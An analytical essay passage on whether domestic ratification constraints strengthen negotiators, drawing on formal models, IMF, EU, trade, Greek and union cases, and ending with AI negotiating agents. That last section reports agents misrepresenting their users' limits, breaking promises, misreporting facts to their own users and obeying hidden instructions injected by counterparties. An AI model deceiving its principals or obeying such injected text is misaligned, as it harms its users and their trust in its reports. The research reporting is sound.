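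Humphreys also re-examined two earlier models in which a domestic constraint harmed the negotiator. In a 1994 model by Jongryn Mo, a tougher domestic veto player could make the negotiator worse off. Humphreys traced this to an assumption that the veto player might take over the negotiating. Without that assumption, the veto neither helped nor harmed the negotiator. In a 2005 model by Tarar, constraints could help presidents and harm leaders in parliamentary systems. That model gave ratifiers a payoff of their own if they refused a deal. When Humphreys removed the payoff, the harm to parliamentary leaders disappeared.

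Both models can still be right. Humphreys accepts that Tarar's result applies when failure is not costly to the ratifiers, and that his own applies when it is. Much therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. A counterparty facing a patient ratifier would like to make its offer final, or at least make the ratifier believe it is, while the ratifier would like to show that the talks can reopen.

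### The price of a senator's support

Anything a ratifier gains may come from her own side. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines how American presidents win Senate approval for arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia.

Most senators know less about weapons than the president does, so they look for signs that a treaty is safe. A hawkish president's signature is reassuring in itself. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other country was going to cheat, so his signature is less reassuring. He may need an endorsement from a senator who specialises in defence, and in the cases studied, the specialists whose support mattered were more hawkish than their colleagues. In return, the specialist can ask for concessions, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover.

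In the model, other senators can trust an endorsement that the president has paid for because they see the size of the payment. The specialist knows whether the treaty is safe and would demand more to endorse an unsafe one, so a moderate payment is evidence that the treaty is safe. The deciding senator also gains, even if she receives none of the payment, because she is less likely to approve a bad treaty or reject a good one.

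The paper compares two pairs of treaties. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had little trouble in the Senate. Nixon's first strategic arms agreement passed 88 to 2 in 1972, and Bush's Moscow Treaty passed without opposition thirty years later. Jimmy Carter came close to a bargain to raise defence spending in return for approval of the SALT II treaty, but a series of crises changed American views of the Soviet Union and made the price too high. Barack Obama agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal, and the New START treaty passed 71 to 26 in 2010.

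Obama plainly valued the Senate's approval, since he promised to spend money modernising the American arsenal to get it. The hawkish senators had reason to be pleased with that bargain, and Russia had to live with the modernised arsenal. But the promise gave the United States no leverage over Russia, which conceded nothing extra.

Kreps and colleagues ask whether a president could have used the same senators to get more out of Moscow, but their model cannot answer this because it treats the foreign country's concession as fixed. They do identify an obstacle. If a president brings a sceptical senator into the talks early and wins the foreign concession she asked for, the senator cannot credibly promise to be satisfied with it, because she can ask for something more after the president signs the treaty and before she votes. The president may then have to make concessions at home even if the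 Senate has already helped him abroad. This is a reason to expect that some of the gain from abroad will be lost, but it does not show that there was no gain.

The paper predicts that Democratic presidents will have to concede more to win Senate ratification as American politics becomes more polarised. That would mean smaller arms cuts and give those presidents a reason to avoid a Senate vote.

### A ratifier who makes both negotiators worse off

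Humphreys mostly supports the Schelling conjecture, but he also constructed an example in which a ratifier harms both negotiators. His example resembles the earlier case of the two trade ministers and the fishing clause.

In this example, each issue runs from 0 to 1. The home minister wants 1 on tariffs and 0 on fishing, the foreign minister wants 0 on both, and the parliament wants 1 on both. Each starts with 10 points and loses points as the deal moves away from what they want. The home minister cares five times as much about fishing as about tariffs, and the foreign minister the reverse. Both ministers are extremely impatient, with discount factors of 0.4, so a perfect deal in the next round is worth only 4 points today. The parliament's discount factor is 0.99.

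Without a ratifier, the foreign minister can propose exactly what he wants, and the home minister accepts because waiting would be worse for her. He scores 10 and she scores 9. If the parliament must ratify the deal, it would reject that proposal, which gives it only 8. It knows that the home minister will propose her own favourite in the next round, which is worth 8.91 to it even after the delay. The foreign minister therefore has to give the parliament 8.91 now.

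He could do this by moving on tariffs alone, but he cares more about tariffs than about fishing, so he loses least by moving to 0.13 on tariffs and 0.42 on fishing. The small concession on tariffs does not make up for the fishing clause, which the home minister hates. Her score falls from 9 to 8.3, and his falls from 10 to 9.7.

The loss arises only when the foreign minister makes the proposal. When the home minister proposes, she still gets what she wants, because the parliament will accept it. These two ministers are more impatient than most trade ministers, though negotiators trying to stop a war or a banking panic might be as impatient. The parliament's score rose from 8 to 8.91, so anyone who thinks a ratification requirement exists to serve the ratifier could call this a success despite the home minister's loss.

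A ratification requirement can also hurt people outside the talks. When two governments negotiate how much each will spend to limit climate change, the whole world benefits from a larger total. A ratification requirement may lower one side's share of the costs without raising that total. In a two-level model of such talks, governments never contribute more under a ratification requirement than they would have agreed to without one. If the leaders face an election instead, contributions can be higher.

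### Leaders who face an election

Most international agreements never go through a formal ratification vote, but leaders in a democracy still have to worry about how voters will react. Melnick and Smith (2022) found in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* that this worry can strengthen a leader's bargaining position in the same way as a ratifier, depending on how voters judge their leaders.

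In the simplest version of the model, a foreign power negotiates with a country before an election, and the winner can try to renegotiate afterwards. The three possible deals have the country concede nothing, a third or two-thirds of what is in dispute. A dovish leader prefers any of these deals to no deal, but a hawkish leader prefers no deal to conceding two-thirds. A hawk who inherits the two-thirds deal can therefore credibly threaten to leave, and the foreign power gives up every concession it had won to keep her in. A dove who inherits the same deal has to keep its terms because she can't credibly make that threat.

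Now suppose a hawk is in office before the election and voters look ahead to what each candidate could achieve afterwards. The one-third deal suits her, but if she signs it, neither she nor her opponent can improve on it later, so voters lose a reason to prefer her. If she cares enough about keeping office, she will turn it down. In the extreme case, which Melnick and Smith consider less plausible in practice, she may sign the two-thirds deal, which she dislikes, because voters will then need a hawk to undo it. Either way, pressure from home has not got her better terms before the election, since she ends up with no deal or with one that concedes more than a dove might.

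The same voters can strengthen a dove. If he signs the two-thirds deal, his hawkish opponent can campaign on renegotiating it, which gives the dove a reason to refuse. The foreign power anticipates this and is more likely to offer him the one-third deal. Melnick and Smith compare the effect to the ratification constraint that Schelling and Putnam described.

Voters who judge a leader on what he has already delivered can also make a dove bargain harder if they dislike large concessions. But if they would welcome any deal, signing the two-thirds deal helps him win the election, and the foreign power demands that deal more often than it would if the talks didn't affect the vote.

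## What the record of treaties, loans and union contracts shows

Much of the theory depends on things that outsiders can't easily observe, such as how patient a legislature is or what the other side knows about it. Researchers studying real negotiations therefore use rougher substitutes. They choose one measure of how hard it should be for a government to win approval at home and another of how good a result it got, then check whether the two are correlated.

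### Powerful workers and softer loans

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and asks for policy changes in return. Since 1987 these have sometimes included changes that workers dislike, such as pension cuts or layoffs at state companies. Caraway, Rickard and Anner (2012), in *International Negotiations and Domestic Politics*, asked whether countries with powerful workers get gentler terms. They read the documents for IMF programmes from 1980 to 2000 and scored each programme on how far it intruded on labour policy.

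The score covers nine areas, including public wages, privatisation, pensions and rules on firing. It gives 4 points for a condition that a country had to meet to receive the money, 3 for a benchmark that the IMF expected the country to meet but would not suspend the loan over, and 1 for a policy that the IMF merely wanted to see. The average was 5.3 points in letters of intent, where governments set out their plans, but only 1.7 in the arrangement letters, which are in effect the loan contracts. Among the countries that borrowed, 41 percent had no labour conditions in their contracts. Bolivia, Chad and Mali each scored more than 60 points in total over the period.

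Workers' power was harder to measure. Many developing countries have no reliable figures on union membership, and the figures that exist can mislead. China, for example, has very high membership but weak unions. Caraway and colleagues therefore used an index that rises with the number of skilled workers per unskilled worker and falls with the share of working-age people who are neither in the labour force nor studying. They reasoned that employers can't easily replace skilled workers when few other people are available.

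Each extra point on this index was associated with a score about 19 percent lower in the letters of intent and about 41 percent lower in the contracts (converted from the published coefficients of −0.211 and −0.526), after controlling for factors including the country's income, debt, size and closeness to the United States. In the most democratic countries the drop in the contracts was about 63 percent, while in autocracies there was no reliable effect. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, so these figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

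Some earlier scholars had expected the opposite. They argued that a government facing opposition at home might want tough conditions so that it could push through unpopular reforms and blame the IMF. If most governments did this with labour reforms, the IMF's conditions would be harsher where workers were stronger.

South Korea is the main example of how workers can get softer loan conditions. It turned to the IMF in late 1997, and the rescue plan meant mass layoffs at conglomerates and state companies. Earlier that year, union protests had forced a two-year delay to a law allowing such layoffs. The president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, brought unions and employers into a commission, which reached an agreement within three weeks. The unions accepted immediate layoffs in return for better labour rights and wider unemployment insurance. Large parts of one of the two union federations then rejected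 the agreement and voted out their leaders. The IMF set few labour conditions and did not ask for lower severance pay, though it favoured this.

Korea therefore scores very well, although its workers fared less well. Caraway and colleagues acknowledge that the IMF got many of the changes it wanted without writing them into the contract. The score measures what a government had to promise on paper, which matters if the government wants room to bargain at home but is an imperfect guide to who kept their job.

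By the IMF's own count, only a quarter of its structural adjustment programmes between 1986 and 1997 finished without interruption, and domestic politics contributed to most of the interruptions. In theory, a side that fears a deal will be rejected may ask for more to make up for the risk. The IMF seems to have asked for less, probably because it wanted to finish the programme and harsher terms would have made a breakdown more likely.

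A country's workers stay powerful or weak for decades, which makes it hard to separate their influence from everything else about the country. Its distance from an election, however, can change from one loan negotiation to the next. Rickard and Caraway (2014), in *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections*, found that labour conditions were less strict in IMF loans negotiated within six months before a democratic election, and stricter the further away the election was. Lasting national differences are therefore a less likely explanation for this pattern. But the timing is not random, because a government has some choice about when to ask for a loan. The IMF might also set less strict conditions before an election because it expects to ask for more afterwards.

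Neither study measures a formal vote on the deal. Workers could strike and voters could vote the government out, but neither group voted on the loan itself, so they are ratifiers only in Putnam's broad sense.

### A chocolate law and the Amsterdam treaty

Every European Union member country must ratify a new EU treaty. Government representatives also negotiate ordinary EU laws in the Council of the EU, but these laws don't need ratification by national parliaments. Where the Council decides by majority, a law also binds the governments that voted against it.

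Bailer and Schneider (2006), in *Nash versus Schelling*, looked for evidence of the Schelling conjecture in ordinary laws. Their opening example is a 1999 dispute over whether chocolate could contain vegetable fats other than cocoa butter. Belgium, France and the Netherlands objected, and Belgian and French manufacturers lobbied hard. They only partly succeeded. The law allowed up to six vegetable fats, provided they came from developing countries, and Britain and Ireland kept an exemption for their milky "household" chocolate.

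*Negotiations as Usual* (2015), Johansson's doctoral thesis from the University of Gothenburg, describes the rest of Bailer and Schneider's study. They compared each government's initial position with what it got on 162 points of dispute in 66 proposed laws. They measured constraint in three ways: the national parliament's power over the government in EU matters, the ideological distance between the government and the parliament's EU committee, and whether the government had made threats. Their baseline was the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. None of the three measures predicted the results significantly better than the baseline did.

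Johansson objects that a parliament's formal powers stay the same from one law to the next, whereas a government may face domestic opposition to a law on chocolate but none to one on fishing. Johansson adds that other governments must hear about the opposition before they can respond to it, and that a government cannot credibly threaten that parliament will refuse a deal if parliament never votes on it. If that last objection is right, the null result does not count against Schelling, who never claimed that a constraint works when it cannot stop a deal.

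The treaty evidence looks more favourable. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, studied the talks among 15 governments that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997. For each country and policy area, they identified the party whose votes would decide ratification and used an opinion poll to check whether that party's voters wanted more European integration. If most did not, the government counted as constrained in that area. Finland was the most constrained on substantive issues, with constraints in five of six areas.

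König and Slapin then treated constraint as if it were patience, using the share of constrained areas as the discount factor in the same kind of alternating-offers model that Humphreys used to divide a dollar. In one version, Finland bargains with the European Parliament, which had no seat at the talks but submitted proposals. Finland's discount factor is 5/6, and the European Parliament's is 0 because it has nobody to answer to at home. The formula gives Finland 83 percent of the distance between their positions.

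To test this, they placed all the governments' positions on a two-dimensional map and measured how far each model's prediction fell from the actual treaty. They compared the bargaining models with simpler ones in which the European Parliament, or the Netherlands as chair of the talks, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

| Model | Distance from the treaty: issues of substance | Distance from the treaty: institutional issues |
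|---|---|---|
| European Parliament makes a single proposal | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| Dutch chair makes a single proposal | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| European Parliament bargains with the most constrained country | 0.70 | 2.07 |
| Dutch chair bargains with the most constrained country | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| European Parliament bargains with Britain | 0.76 | 4.15 |
| Dutch chair bargains with Britain | 1.18 | 2.18 |

On substantive issues, the models with the most constrained country, Finland, come closer to the treaty than the single-proposal models do. König and Slapin take this as support for Schelling. On institutional issues, where Denmark was the most constrained, the single-proposal models do slightly better than the best bargaining model.

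Even the good fit on substance is limited evidence that constraints give a country bargaining power, because that assumption is built into the model. The test can show only that the assumption fits one treaty better than a few alternatives do. Britain was included in the comparison because it was the least keen on integration, and the European Parliament's game with Britain fits almost as well as its game with Finland (0.76 against 0.70). The treaty could have ended up close to what reluctant countries wanted because they were reluctant, rather than because of their parliaments.

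Denmark is the most persuasive single case. Its position was the closest to the final treaty. Its constitution required either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum, and the negotiators remembered that Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, Maastricht, in 1992. But a country's position can also be close to the final treaty because it was moderate to begin with.

König and Slapin summarise an earlier study of the same treaty, by Simon Hug and Thomas König, which found that countries with constraints in more areas gained more. It also found that the negotiators dropped contentious issues so that everyone could ratify what was left, which protected constrained countries rather than giving them leverage.

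König and Slapin also found that a reluctant parliament seemed to help only governments that were less keen on integration than average. Austria and Denmark fit this description. The French and Italian governments were keener, had reluctant parliaments, and ended up relatively far from what they wanted. The sample is tiny, since only six countries had a divided government on any substantive issue.

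### Why treaties might differ from everyday laws

In a conference paper, *Behavioural Effects of Domestic Constraints in EU Council Negotiations*, Johansson summed up earlier research as finding some support for Schelling in "grand bargains" but none in lawmaking. The obvious explanation is that treaties need ratification and laws do not, but the contrast might instead come from how the studies measured constraint. The Amsterdam studies measured it area by area, while the study of ordinary laws relied mainly on fixed features of each country's parliament.

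Johansson's thesis helps a little with this, because it applies one measure to bodies with different voting rules. He interviewed 36 national negotiators and used a survey of 249, all from the committees that prepare the Council's decisions. Respondents named the countries that often brought up their domestic constraints and the countries that were influential. This gave each country a share of the mentions on each question in each committee.

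A country with one percentage point more of the mentions for domestic constraints had, on average, 0.14 points more of the mentions for influence, after allowing for the size of its economy. The highest share any country received for constraints, 30 percent, would mean a little over 4 extra points of influence, roughly what a country would gain by having Germany's economy instead of Austria's. The effect was 0.10 in committees that decide by majority and 0.27 in those that need unanimity. The ratification explanation would predict this difference, because a government can hold out for its parliament's sake only if the others can't outvote it.

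Other results fit less well. The effect disappeared for countries with economies smaller than Finland's. Johansson expected a strong parliament to make a government's complaints more credible, but he found no reliable effect for governments with the strongest parliaments or for those without a parliamentary majority. He suggests that a government with a strong parliament may be influential without having to mention its parliament.

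Influence here means a reputation among colleagues, and Johansson concedes that it may be the cause rather than the effect, since influential negotiators may feel freer to mention domestic constraints. His interviews also suggest that negotiators mention these constraints mainly to show which issues matter most to them, as a first step towards trading support, and seldom as a threat. A government that gets what it wants on transport by conceding on taxes may not be better off overall.

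### The farm deal that France reopened

The farm talks in the Uruguay Round, the world trade negotiations of 1986 to 1993, allow something fairly close to a direct comparison of offers with and without a veto. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) describes the talks in detail.

In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States first proposed abolishing all farm subsidies by 2000. The European Commission, which negotiates on trade for the member countries, needed a position that every government would accept, and France wanted to keep export subsidies. The Commission could therefore offer so little that ministers failed to finish the round in December 1990 and again a year later. In 1992 the member countries reformed their farm policy and gave the Commission more freedom. That November it reached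 the Blair House agreement with the United States. Europe would cut the volume of its subsidised exports by 21 percent, its spending on export subsidies by 36 percent and its internal price support by 20 percent over six years.

France rejected the agreement, and French farmers protested violently. In March 1993 a new government took office after a campaign in which the agreement was a central issue, and it threatened to veto the whole round. In September the member countries agreed to ask the Americans for a "clarification", to monitor the Commission constantly and to approve the final result by consensus. The American government at first refused to renegotiate but eventually agreed to weaken the original terms. A member of the US delegation later wrote that the Americans had made "very significant concessions", which helped French farmers in particular.

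The Commission got a better deal after the French veto returned than it had when the veto was weak. This is the closest thing in the treaty evidence to a direct observation of leverage, because the other side changed its offer. The comparison is imperfect because the protests and the new government had also changed what France wanted, and the Americans were short of time. Their fast-track authority, under which Congress would vote on the deal without amending it, was due to expire on 15 December 1993.

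The veto also had drawbacks. It contributed to two failed attempts to finish the round, and Clark and colleagues attribute the first agreement to a temporary weakening of the veto. Most of the other member countries had been content with the original deal. French farmers gained most from reopening the deal, while everyone in Europe who wanted the trade round to succeed shared the risk of its collapse.

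Clark and colleagues also report a statistical study by Duchesne of cases from 1975 to 1993 in which the United States accused a trading partner of unfair practices under a law known as Section 301. American negotiators got less of what they wanted from partners whose governments faced more institutional constraints at home. They did much better against Japan, where a government with a majority controls the legislature, than against Europe.

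But a trade war would also have hurt Japan more than Europe. Relative to the size of their economies, the United States and Europe were about equally exposed to an interruption of trade, whereas Japan was roughly four times as exposed as the United States. Clark and colleagues accept that this symmetry may partly explain Europe's resistance to American demands. Europe might have resisted just as well with a single government and no vetoes.

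### Greece's referendum in 2015

France could threaten to block the trade round because it could manage without a deal. Greece's government tried a similar refusal in the summer of 2015, even though it needed a loan.

The prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum for 5 July on the terms that Greece's European creditors and the IMF had proposed for further lending, and he campaigned for a no. About 61 percent of voters voted no. By then the banks had been closed for a week, and Greeks could withdraw only €60 a day from cash machines. Eight days after the vote, Tsipras accepted terms that were broadly as strict on taxes and pensions, and in some respects stricter. They included a plan to put €50 billion of state assets into a privatisation fund.

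Greece's poor no-agreement point weakened the referendum as leverage, even though it seemed an ideal case for the Schelling conjecture, with a public vote and a clear result that the negotiator could cite. Without a loan, Greece faced the collapse of its banks and probably an exit from the euro, which most Greeks wanted to keep. Tsipras had also told voters that a no would strengthen his position in the talks and would not take Greece out of the euro. Creditors could therefore conclude that voters had rejected the proposal in the hope of a better one, and that many would still prefer the same terms to no deal. With its banks closed, Greece also could not wait long, unlike Humphreys's patient ratifier, who can turn down an acceptable deal and wait for the next offer.

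Greece did get some things it had not been offered in June. The new loan was worth up to €86 billion over three years, while the earlier proposal was for a short extension, and the budget targets for the first years were easier. It is hard to credit the referendum with the easier targets, because the economy had deteriorated so much over the summer that the old ones were unrealistic.

Five years earlier, protest without a vote may have achieved more. Greeks held mass protests before the country's first bailout in 2010, and the agreed terms protected the lowest-paid workers from cuts to public wages and pensions and set no binding targets for laying off state employees. Caraway and colleagues attribute these compromises partly to the protests.

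### Second offers in union contracts

Union contracts are the most familiar setting for a ratification vote, and one in which the parties usually have to go back to the table after a refusal. In September 2024, leaders of the machinists' union at Boeing agreed a four-year contract with the company and recommended it to about 33,000 members. The terms changed a good deal before the members accepted:

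| Date of the vote | Pay rise over four years | Bonus for ratifying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 25% | $3,000 | About 95% against |
| 23 October 2024 | 35% | $7,000 | 64% against |
| 4 November 2024 | 38% | $12,000 | 59% in favour |

If the leaders had been free to sign, they would have accepted the contract with the 25 percent raise. Instead, the members went on strike for 53 days, which cost them about 14 percent of a year's wages. By the end of the contract, the final terms would pay them more each year than the first terms would have, by at least 13 percent of their old wage. They did not win back the traditional pension that many of them had wanted most.

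This looks like leverage, since Boeing raised its offer twice after a refusal. But the refusals came with a strike, and would have put far less pressure on the company if everyone had stayed at work. The first offer also may not be a fair baseline. An employer that expects members to reject whatever their leaders bring back has a reason to hold some money back for the second round. In that case, the members had to strike for part of an increase that they might have had at the start if their leaders had been able to sign without a vote.

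Two votes in 2026 show how the consequences of rejecting a deal depend on the terms that remain in force. In August, United Auto Workers members at the machinery maker John Deere rejected the company's proposal to extend their contract to 2029, according to a union statement (UAW, 2026). The existing contract covers 10,000 workers at nine plants and runs until 31 October 2027, according to Labor Notes' *Deere Workers Reject Contract Extension* (2026). Members could therefore reject the extension without having to strike and keep working under their existing terms, though they gave up whatever the extension would have added. Whether they gain anything by waiting depends on what Deere offers in 2027.

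City employees in Portland, Oregon, had a harder choice because they were already on strike. About 83 percent of those voting rejected a tentative agreement with the city in early December, according to OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026). Their union, CPPW (2026), announced that the strike was continuing into its 25th day. The city can infer from such a large majority that a small improvement probably won't be enough, but the members lose pay until the city responds.

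Cases like Boeing's can't establish how often rejecting a contract leaves workers better off. Newspapers give more coverage to large strikes that end in large raises than to a small union that votes a contract down and accepts nearly the same one a month later. A proper count would include every rejected agreement, the next offer and the wages lost in between. Even that would miss the members who got a good first offer because their employer feared they would reject a worse one.

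### Missing deals and tougher governments

Most of this evidence comes from negotiations that ended in an agreement, so it overstates the support for the Schelling conjecture. Suppose that negotiators without a ratifier get 50 points out of 100. Ten others have demanding ratifiers. Six of them get 60 points, and the other four fail to reach a deal and get nothing. A researcher who looks only at signed agreements will conclude that a ratifier adds 10 points. But across all ten negotiations, the side with a ratifier averaged 36 points, so the ratifier lowered its average by 14 points.

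The IMF research deals with this problem better than the rest. Caraway and colleagues re-ran their analysis with a method that first estimates which countries borrow and then examines the loan terms. The results hardly changed, and countries with powerful workers were no less likely than others to enter a programme. The correction depends on how accurately it estimates who borrows, but it makes it unlikely that the terms look softer only because the toughest negotiations failed and produced no loans to study.

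The other bias arises because constrained governments may also have different preferences. A government that dislikes layoffs will resist them in IMF negotiations whether or not its unions are strong, and strong unions may help to elect such governments. Caraway and colleagues therefore split the democracies by ideology. Where workers were powerful, loan contracts tended to be softer under left-wing governments and also under centre and right-wing governments, which have less reason to share the unions' aims. The effect was larger under left-wing governments, so preferences may explain some of it, though probably not all. This comparison rests on only 113 observations.

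The Amsterdam results are weaker evidence. König and Slapin measured constraint by whether a party's voters wanted integration, but voters' reluctance could easily have shaped what the government itself asked for. Their study is consistent with the Schelling conjecture but adds little independent support. Bailer and Schneider's null result supports only the narrow claim that a parliament's general strength does not get a government better laws when the parliament has no vote on them.

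That leaves the IMF loans as the best statistical evidence, and the farm talks and Boeing as cases in which the other side visibly improved its offer after a refusal. In all three, the people the deal had to satisfy could do serious damage if it didn't. Korean unions could paralyse the conglomerates even without a vote on the loan, French ministers could block a world trade agreement, and machinists could stop aircraft production. Greek voters had the most formal power to refuse, but a refusal would have hurt them far more than their creditors.

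## Whether a human veto gives leverage to a side that sends an AI agent

Boeing's machinists and the French government got better offers because their refusal would have seriously harmed the other side. Someone who sends an AI agent to sell a used bicycle can do much less harm by refusing a deal, because the buyer can look for another bicycle. Whether the seller's veto gets her a better price therefore depends more on what the buyer believes about her than on the harm she can do.

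The argument that a human veto helps the side sending an AI agent is an inference from older theory. Schelling and Humphreys wrote about human negotiators, and neither considered an agent whose owner can rewrite its instructions during the talks.

### Why an agent's word is cheap

When a human negotiator says that her boss won't go any lower, it may be true, and the boss may be hard to reach. An AI agent can say the same thing effortlessly, and its owner can change its instructions in seconds. Pan and colleagues looked for cases where agents presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed limit. In one, the user called a target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Such claims were almost unrelated to how much the agents' side earned.

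*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises for their own benefit. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) warns that agents that cannot make credible commitments may have an incentive to deceive or manipulate each other, and develops contracts between them as a remedy.

A counterparty can also attack the agent. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 freely downloadable models as negotiators for a simulated owner. Some of the other side's messages contained hidden instructions, such as to accept the offer or hand over a passport number. Depending on the model, the agents obeyed in 5 to 57 percent of these negotiations. An owner is harder to override this way if she reads the terms before they bind her.

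The owner also has a stake in the result. Humphreys's ratifier needed at least a small share of the deal to have a reason to hold out for more, and someone selling her own bicycle keeps the whole price. A veto therefore gives the final decision to someone who has to live with it, which is a good argument for the veto as protection but a weaker one for it as leverage.

### A person who can say no can also say yes

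In most of the treaty cases, the ratifier wanted something different from the negotiator. Carter could point to senators who were tougher than he was. When a private person sends an AI agent, she both writes its instructions and ratifies the deal, so her veto doesn't involve anyone tougher than she is.

A human veto may even weaken the owner's position. Schelling's board of directors was strong because it couldn't meet again to authorise a higher price. An owner who answers her agent's messages can still authorise a lower one, so the buyer can ask the agent to show her a low offer, and she may take it. She is then haggling as usual, and the buyer doesn't have to believe what she says about her limit.

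Companies are closer to the treaty cases. If a sales team's agent negotiates a contract that the finance director has to approve, the director may care more about the price than the team does and may be harder to reach. By the older theory, this makes leverage more likely than when the same person sends the agent and approves the deal.

But the veto gives leverage only if the director reviews the contract. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers that they could not afford to negotiate with one by one. Such a firm can hardly afford to have a manager study each finished contract either. Its managers would probably end up approving contracts with little review, and a supplier that deals with the firm often would notice.

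The agent also influences what the ratifier knows. In about 13 percent of the negotiations that Pan and colleagues ran with a user present, the agent misreported something to its own user. One told its user that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another gave its user two minutes to object before it closed the deal, although there was no time limit. If the agent talks its user into a bad deal, the other side does not need to improve its offer.

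### Writing a price floor into the agent

The owner could instead give the agent a minimum price and let it close any deal at or above that price. Suppose her bicycle is worth $200 to her and $300 to the buyer, and the buyer makes a final offer of $201. If she has a veto, she will approve the offer, because $201 is better than keeping the bicycle. If the agent has a minimum of $280 that the buyer can see and nobody can change, the buyer has to pay at least $280 to get the bicycle.

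The floor works better here because it can rule out prices that she would actually accept, and because nobody has to wait for her to read her messages.

Its weakness is that it cannot adjust. If the buyer's limit turns out to be $260, a floor of $280 prevents a sale that both wanted, whereas the owner could have approved $255. Suppose she knows only that the buyer's limit is somewhere between $200 and $300, with every value equally likely, and that a buyer who can afford the floor pays exactly that. With a floor of *f* dollars, her average gain is

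(*f* − 200)(300 − *f*) / 100

Her average gain is largest, at $25, when her floor is $250, but half of the negotiations then fail. If she had split the difference with every buyer, she would also have gained $25 on average and sold the bicycle every time. The floor helps her only if she would otherwise have got less than an even split.

Owners may also be too cautious to use a floor well. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which human bargainers who could commit beforehand to rejecting low offers used this power less than theory predicts.

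A limit that exists only in an agent's written instructions may not hold. The models in Liu's tests agreed to terms worse than the owner's limit in 1 to 26 percent of negotiations, and 16 of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Liu had programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the limit once it learned it. When a simple rule-based agent added one sentence stating its limit, its average share of the possible gain fell from 70 percent to zero.

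In those tests, the limit was the worst deal the owner would accept, and revealing it always leaves her worse off if the opponent uses it. Under Schelling's tactic, she would instead announce a minimum above her true one.

Combining a floor with a veto is difficult. Liu's simulated owner used two thresholds. The agent could accept any offer above the higher one without asking, had to ask about offers between the two, and could never accept an offer below the lower one. This is a sensible way to protect an owner without asking her about every offer, but a buyer who knows about the middle range knows that the higher threshold isn't final.

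### An agent that does not mind waiting

In Humphreys's model, a ratifier improves the terms only if she is more patient than the negotiator. An AI agent doesn't lose wages or sleep during long talks. If it bargains as though its discount factor were 0.99 and its owner's discount factor is 0.95, her veto adds no leverage, because the agent already rejects every offer that she would reject in the hope of a better one.

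The owner may be less patient than her agent, and the other side can then wait for her to tell the agent to settle. Delay harms her, and the agent can hold out only as long as she allows. A well-informed counterparty would therefore pay more attention to her circumstances than to the agent's. The objection from patience is strongest when she leaves the agent alone and approves only the final deal.

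### A counterparty that can guess the minimum

The other side's AI might also predict the lowest offer the owner would approve. In the earlier 100-point example, a counterparty who knew only that the ratifier's minimum was between 50 and 70 offered 70 to be safe. If the counterparty's AI works out that the minimum is 52, the counterparty can offer 52 instead, and the ratifier loses the 18 points she had gained from the uncertainty.

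Prediction can also help a demanding ratifier get a deal. When the counterparty knew only that her minimum was between 20 and 100, its best offer was 60, which she would refuse if her minimum were 70. If it can predict that minimum, it offers 70 and she accepts. She still gains nothing beyond her minimum, but the talks don't fail because the offer was too low.

So far, AI models seem poor at using this kind of information. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models bargain over groceries and told only one side the other's limit. With all five models, the informed side got the smaller share of the gain, although standard theory predicts that it will get most of it. When Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides and only the seller knew both limits, the seller got 28 percent of the available gain and the buyer 69 percent. The uninformed side set a demanding anchor,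 and the informed side moved towards it.

This weakness may not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model to maximise its earnings as a buyer, and told it the seller's limit. The training shifted the price in the model's favour by about 45 percent of the available gain. A real counterparty, however, would first have to estimate the limit.

### Instructions that the other side can see

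Most of these arguments depend on the other side knowing about the veto and believing in it. Economists have studied a similar problem called strategic delegation, in which someone hires an agent on terms designed to change how an opponent behaves.

Suppose an owner secretly tells her agent to reject anything below 70 points out of 100. The other side cannot see the instruction and makes the final offer it would have made anyway, say 50. The agent rejects it, and the owner gets nothing. She would have done better to let the agent accept 50. The other side can work this out, so it has no reason to offer more.

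Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reached a similar conclusion about hidden contracts in general. Such contracts cannot commit the owner if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. But Katz thought that these conditions usually don't hold. An owner may need to pay a human agent by results to make her work hard, and that contract can commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a salesperson who earns a bonus only on prices above $70 has a reason to hold out for $70, even if the buyer has never seen her contract.

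An AI agent needs no bonus to make an effort, so this exception probably matters less for it. The exception could still apply to a human who ratifies the agent's deals. If a purchasing manager's pay depends on how much she saves, a supplier who hasn't seen her company's rules can still guess that she will refuse expensive contracts. This is an inference from Katz's result. The effect again favours companies over private users, who have no such contract with themselves.

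Visible contracts can do much more. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, showed that when everyone knows the contracts between the players and their agents, any efficient outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is efficient, or "Pareto optimal", if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. If the players are dividing 100 points, every division that uses up all the points is efficient. Visible contracts therefore make commitment possible, but a bargainer can't conclude from this result that her side will gain.

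The contracts also must not change after the other side has seen them. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before these become common knowledge, and finds that the contracts keep their strategic value. The owner of an AI agent could keep changing its instructions after the other side had read them, which is a more serious problem.

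Software might eventually solve this problem. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* argues that computer systems could be much better at showing each other their internal workings and at making commitments that depend on what the other does. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that it is difficult to commit by letting others read one's code, since they may not be able to inspect all of it and the owner may change it later. Even if a language model's instructions never change, reading them isn't enough, because the agent may not follow them.

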